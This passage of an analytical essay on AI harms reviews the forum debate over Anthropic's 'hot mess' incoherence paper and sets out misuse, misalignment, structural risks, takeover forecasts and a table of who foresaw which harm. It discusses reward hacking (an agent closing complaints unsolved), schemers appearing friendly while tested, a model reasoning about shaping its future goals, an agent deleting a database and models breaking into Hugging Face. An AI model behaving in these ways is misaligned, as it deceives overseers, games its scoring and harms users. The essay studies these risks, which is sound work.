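The paper drew detailed criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan, but the paper's definition would count an extremely capable system that almost never failed as highly incoherent if its few failures were random. The researchers conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. They now write "error-incoherence"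 and have revised the blog post.

RobertM also thought the abstract overstated the results on model size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, the variance share fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that smarter systems had been less consistent in two of three settings.

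One of those two settings was the experiment with very small models. The other was a 2023 survey in which Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some scientists ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but the scientists disagreed widely about which entities were coherent. RobertM's argument is stronger, because an opinion survey and a toy experiment are weak grounds for predicting the failures of much larger models.

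The finding about length is much firmer, and RobertM did not dispute it, but it may be less informative than it looks. One commenter called it trivially obvious, arguing that any model makes more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason for misaligned behaviour to increase at the same rate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the pattern across attempts at the same question could come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the listed answers than a short one can. This is a good objection to the multiple-choice results, but it applies less obviously to the software problems, which have no listed answers and showed the same pattern.

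The disagreement about deception is harder to settle. RobertM complained that the paper in effect assumes that systems won't scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. Replying to another commenter under the post, RobertM said that schemers could look inconsistent but friendly while researchers were measuring them. Both points can be true, because Sohl-Dickstein was classifying a schemer's harmful actions and RobertM was questioning whether anyone would see them in a test.

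David Johnston, who defended the paper in the same discussion, gave the most useful argument for its relevance. A very capable system with the wrong goal should know how to reach it, so it should fail in the same way repeatedly. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. Even he thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming. That seems about right, particularly as the researchers tested the models in summer 2025 and developers have released far more capable ones since.

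### Erratic failure can still be somebody's fault

Neither bias nor variance measures intent. A poisoner may deliberately vary the dose to avoid suspicion, which produces high variance, while a nurse who misreads the same scale every morning has high bias without meaning any harm. Another commenter pointed out that randomising is the best strategy in many games, so a system can vary its behaviour because it is good at pursuing a goal.

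In the forum exchange, RobertM argued that the very small models had missed their target because they lacked ability, not "propensity", and Sohl-Dickstein asked whether he meant a word like "intention". Whichever word is better, a bias score can't distinguish a model that fails to do what its developer wanted from one that is trying to do something else.

High variance doesn't make harm inadvertent either. Nobody can tell which of the assistant's answers will be 16, but anyone who has seen it answer 4, 16, 7 and 13 knows that its next answer may be badly wrong. That is enough to make the harm foreseeable, because foreseeability usually requires warning only of the general kind of harm.

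In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein considered inconsistent systems to have an advantage, because their failures are less likely to come as a surprise. A system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas inconsistency would be "obvious at every stage of development". If he is right, developers would have the least excuse under the forecast of "industrial accidents". A company could plausibly say that its tests had not revealed a hidden, consistent fault, but not that they had failed to reveal visibly erratic behavior.

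He is probably too confident about rare failures, though. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs has only a 0.03 percent chance of appearing in 30 attempts. In a product that runs a million tasks a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day. The developer might therefore be surprised at first, but it would soon know about the failure if it read customer complaints.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, is more helpful about what a developer could do. An agent may lose track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, in which case repeating the warning just before a risky step should help. It may fail to look for information that a single query would have found, in which case prompting it to check should help. Or it may have everything it needs and still choose badly, in which case only better training is likely to help.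 The post predicts that lost warnings will explain most of the inconsistency but does not test this. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had not read the hosting company's documentation, so it seems to have failed in the second way. If a developer omits any of these remedies, a victim's lawyer could ask why.

### People who mean harm

Predicting that people will misuse AI requires no theory of how machines fail. Deepfake fraud has already driven much of the recent growth in recorded incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. It also described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers from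 several countries were using its Gemini models to research targets and write phishing messages, but it had not yet seen them achieve a breakthrough that changed the overall threat. Both publications are from early in the year, and models have become much better at hacking since.

Threat reports cover only misuse, so they can't show that misuse will outnumber mistakes. A company that bans a fraudster's account has a reason to publicise it, but few companies publish a comparable count of their own agents' mistakes.

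Misuse may also become less effective in some fields. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects AI to eventually help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers. He argues that developers neglect security partly because fixing bugs competes with building new features, and that cheap AI coding removes much of that conflict. Hospitals and city halls that can't pay for security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks all day. Attackers may adopt the technology faster in the short run, and he is less sure about biological weapons.

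The argument is plausible for software but much weaker for fraud. For example, a software update would not have helped the Arup employee who thought he was looking at his company's chief financial officer.

Misuse is, by definition, harm that the user intends. The developer doesn't intend it but often knows about it, since developers write many of the threat reports themselves. A company that has published a report on how scammers use its voice-cloning tool can't later claim it had no reason to expect the next scam. Such general awareness would seldom support a criminal conviction, but it could support a negligence claim if the company ignored a cheap precaution.

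### Systems that pursue the wrong aim

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano co-invented a standard method for training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In his opening lecture, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

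One reason to worry is that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping anyone. A customer-service agent that earns points for closing complaints may learn to close them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent would be misaligned even though it had learned the behaviour from the developer's scoring.

This worry conflicts with the hot mess forecast less than it seems to. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe that what training rewarded on those tasks was close to what people wanted. They would expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if the training objective were badly specified. The complaint-closing agent is an example, since it would fail in the same direction every time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often developers will reward the wrong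 thing. That depends on human decisions, so we can't settle it by measuring a model's consistency on exam questions.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Barak is less alarmed because of how current models fail. They follow the letter of an instruction but miss its spirit, or they finish a task by breaking rules the user would obviously have wanted them to respect. They generally don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and admits that it may not last. The 2026 break-ins fit his description fairly well, because the models that reached Hugging Face were looking for information they needed for their task. The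 break-ins also show how much damage bounded misalignment can do.

Evidence from October 2026 bears on whether incidents will remain inadvertent. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Although its apparent aim was benign, the behaviour involves a concern for the future that would not be expected of an incoherent "hot mess".

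In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). The company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, much less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

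METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the company could show in court that it had studied the danger and concluded that it was small, and that METR, an outside reviewer, had tentatively agreed. That would be good evidence against recklessness. A prosecutor could answer that METR had also warned Anthropic that it might not notice if the danger grew. The outcome would probably depend on what the company did after October.

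### Accidents that people chose to risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that sorting dangers into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm. Investigators look for a person who abused the technology or a system that malfunctioned, and miss the pressures that made either likely. One of their examples is the Uber crash in Tempe. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking partly because they feared that frequent sharp braking would make it compare badly with competitors' cars. The law dealt with the driver's inattention, but a structural explanation also covers the competition between companies, which gave each manager a reason to compromise on safety even though none wanted anyone to die.

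Barak thinks that if the transition to very advanced AI goes badly, the cause will most likely be structural. He also calls this a "hot mess", but he means a disorderly world, not an inconsistent model. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his scenario, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and restricts the best models to the laboratories and national security, and China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

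The last step in that story is clearly intended. Most of the earlier steps are also deliberate, and the people who took them could foresee some of the danger. So even a catastrophe that nobody planned can result largely from decisions that people made knowing some of the risk.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the word "accident" in a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that it suggests a technical slip that nobody could fairly be blamed for, which hides the choice to accept the risk. The people who build a dangerous system may know that it could cause a disaster and go ahead anyway, often because they expect a rival to build it if they don't.

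According to Gibbs, Christiano told his audience in lectures that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". He evidently meant that nobody would want it to happen, but he can't have meant that it would be inadvertent, since he was publicly predicting it as a member of OpenAI's board.

Courts recognised Krueger's point long before AI. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a 17-year-old held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against his friend's side in a game of "Russian poker" and pulled the trigger three times. He said he had not expected it to fire, and the two were on good terms. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld his conviction for second-degree murder.

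AI developers have two answers that Malone lacked. They can say that the benefits justify the risk, which would be a defence to recklessness if a jury agreed. They can also say that the danger would exist without them, because their competitors would build the same thing. This may well be true, and it is a good reason for governments to regulate the whole industry instead of relying on one company's restraint. But it is a poor defence for the company, just as a driver who kills someone in a street race is still to blame even if the others would have raced without him.

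### Odds

Few forecasters have put numbers on these causes, and most of the available numbers concern catastrophes. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to a broader outcome, in which misalignment stops people from living normally within a year because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. He said a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different events and conditions. But they are all one expert's judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them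 against.

Barak ranks the causes without giving percentages. He also thinks things will more likely than not turn out well, so when he favors structural causes, he is guessing at what would explain a bad outcome he doesn't expect.

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey in which 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe. The scenarios included misuse, war and several kinds of misaligned AI. None was rated much more likely than the others, and the respondents disagreed considerably. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how uncertain the question was then than of the odds today.

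None of these forecasts covers ordinary incidents. The hot mess results don't either, because they measure shares of benchmark errors rather than shares of real-world harms. A model might fail erratically a thousand times without hurting anyone, then cause terrible harm the one time it pursues the wrong aim. The safest guess is that fraud and ordinary mistakes will remain the most common incidents, and that misalignment will become relatively more important as companies give agents more access and less supervision.

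### The same harm from four standpoints

Whether any of this harm counts as inadvertent depends on whose knowledge is at issue. The table below uses one example for each forecast. In the first, a dosing assistant suggests 16 milligrams instead of 10. In the second, a scammer clones a voice to steal money. In the third, an agent that earns points for closing complaints buries a safety warning. In the last, rival suppliers rush to put AI agents in control of a power grid, and the agents' combined reactions cause a blackout.

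The entries assume an ordinary user or operator, and a developer that has read its own test results and the public warnings of 2026. An AI system is not a responsible person, so the last column applies the terms only by analogy, to show whether the harm was part of what the system was trying to bring about.

| Forecast | User | Deployer | Developer | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Erratic failure** (wrong dose) | Inadvertent, unless the nurse has seen other wild answers | Inadvertent until complaints arrive | Unintended, but not inadvertent if tests showed scattered answers | Unintended |
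| **Misuse** (voice-cloning fraud) | Intended | Unintended, and inadvertent if nothing about the account looked suspicious | Unintended, but seldom inadvertent once fraud with the tool is well known | Usually unintended, since the tool only produces the voice |
| **Misaligned conduct** (buried warning) | Inadvertent on the part of the customer who complained | Inadvertent, unless staff knew that the agent closed unsolved complaints | Unintended, but not inadvertent if the developer knew that the scoring rewarded this | Closing the complaint is intended; any later injury is at most a foreseen side effect |
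| **Structural causes** (blackout) | Inadvertent on the part of households | Unintended, but not inadvertent if managers accepted the danger to keep up with rivals | Unintended, but not inadvertent if the developer knew that the agents were unready | Unintended, even if every agent works as designed |
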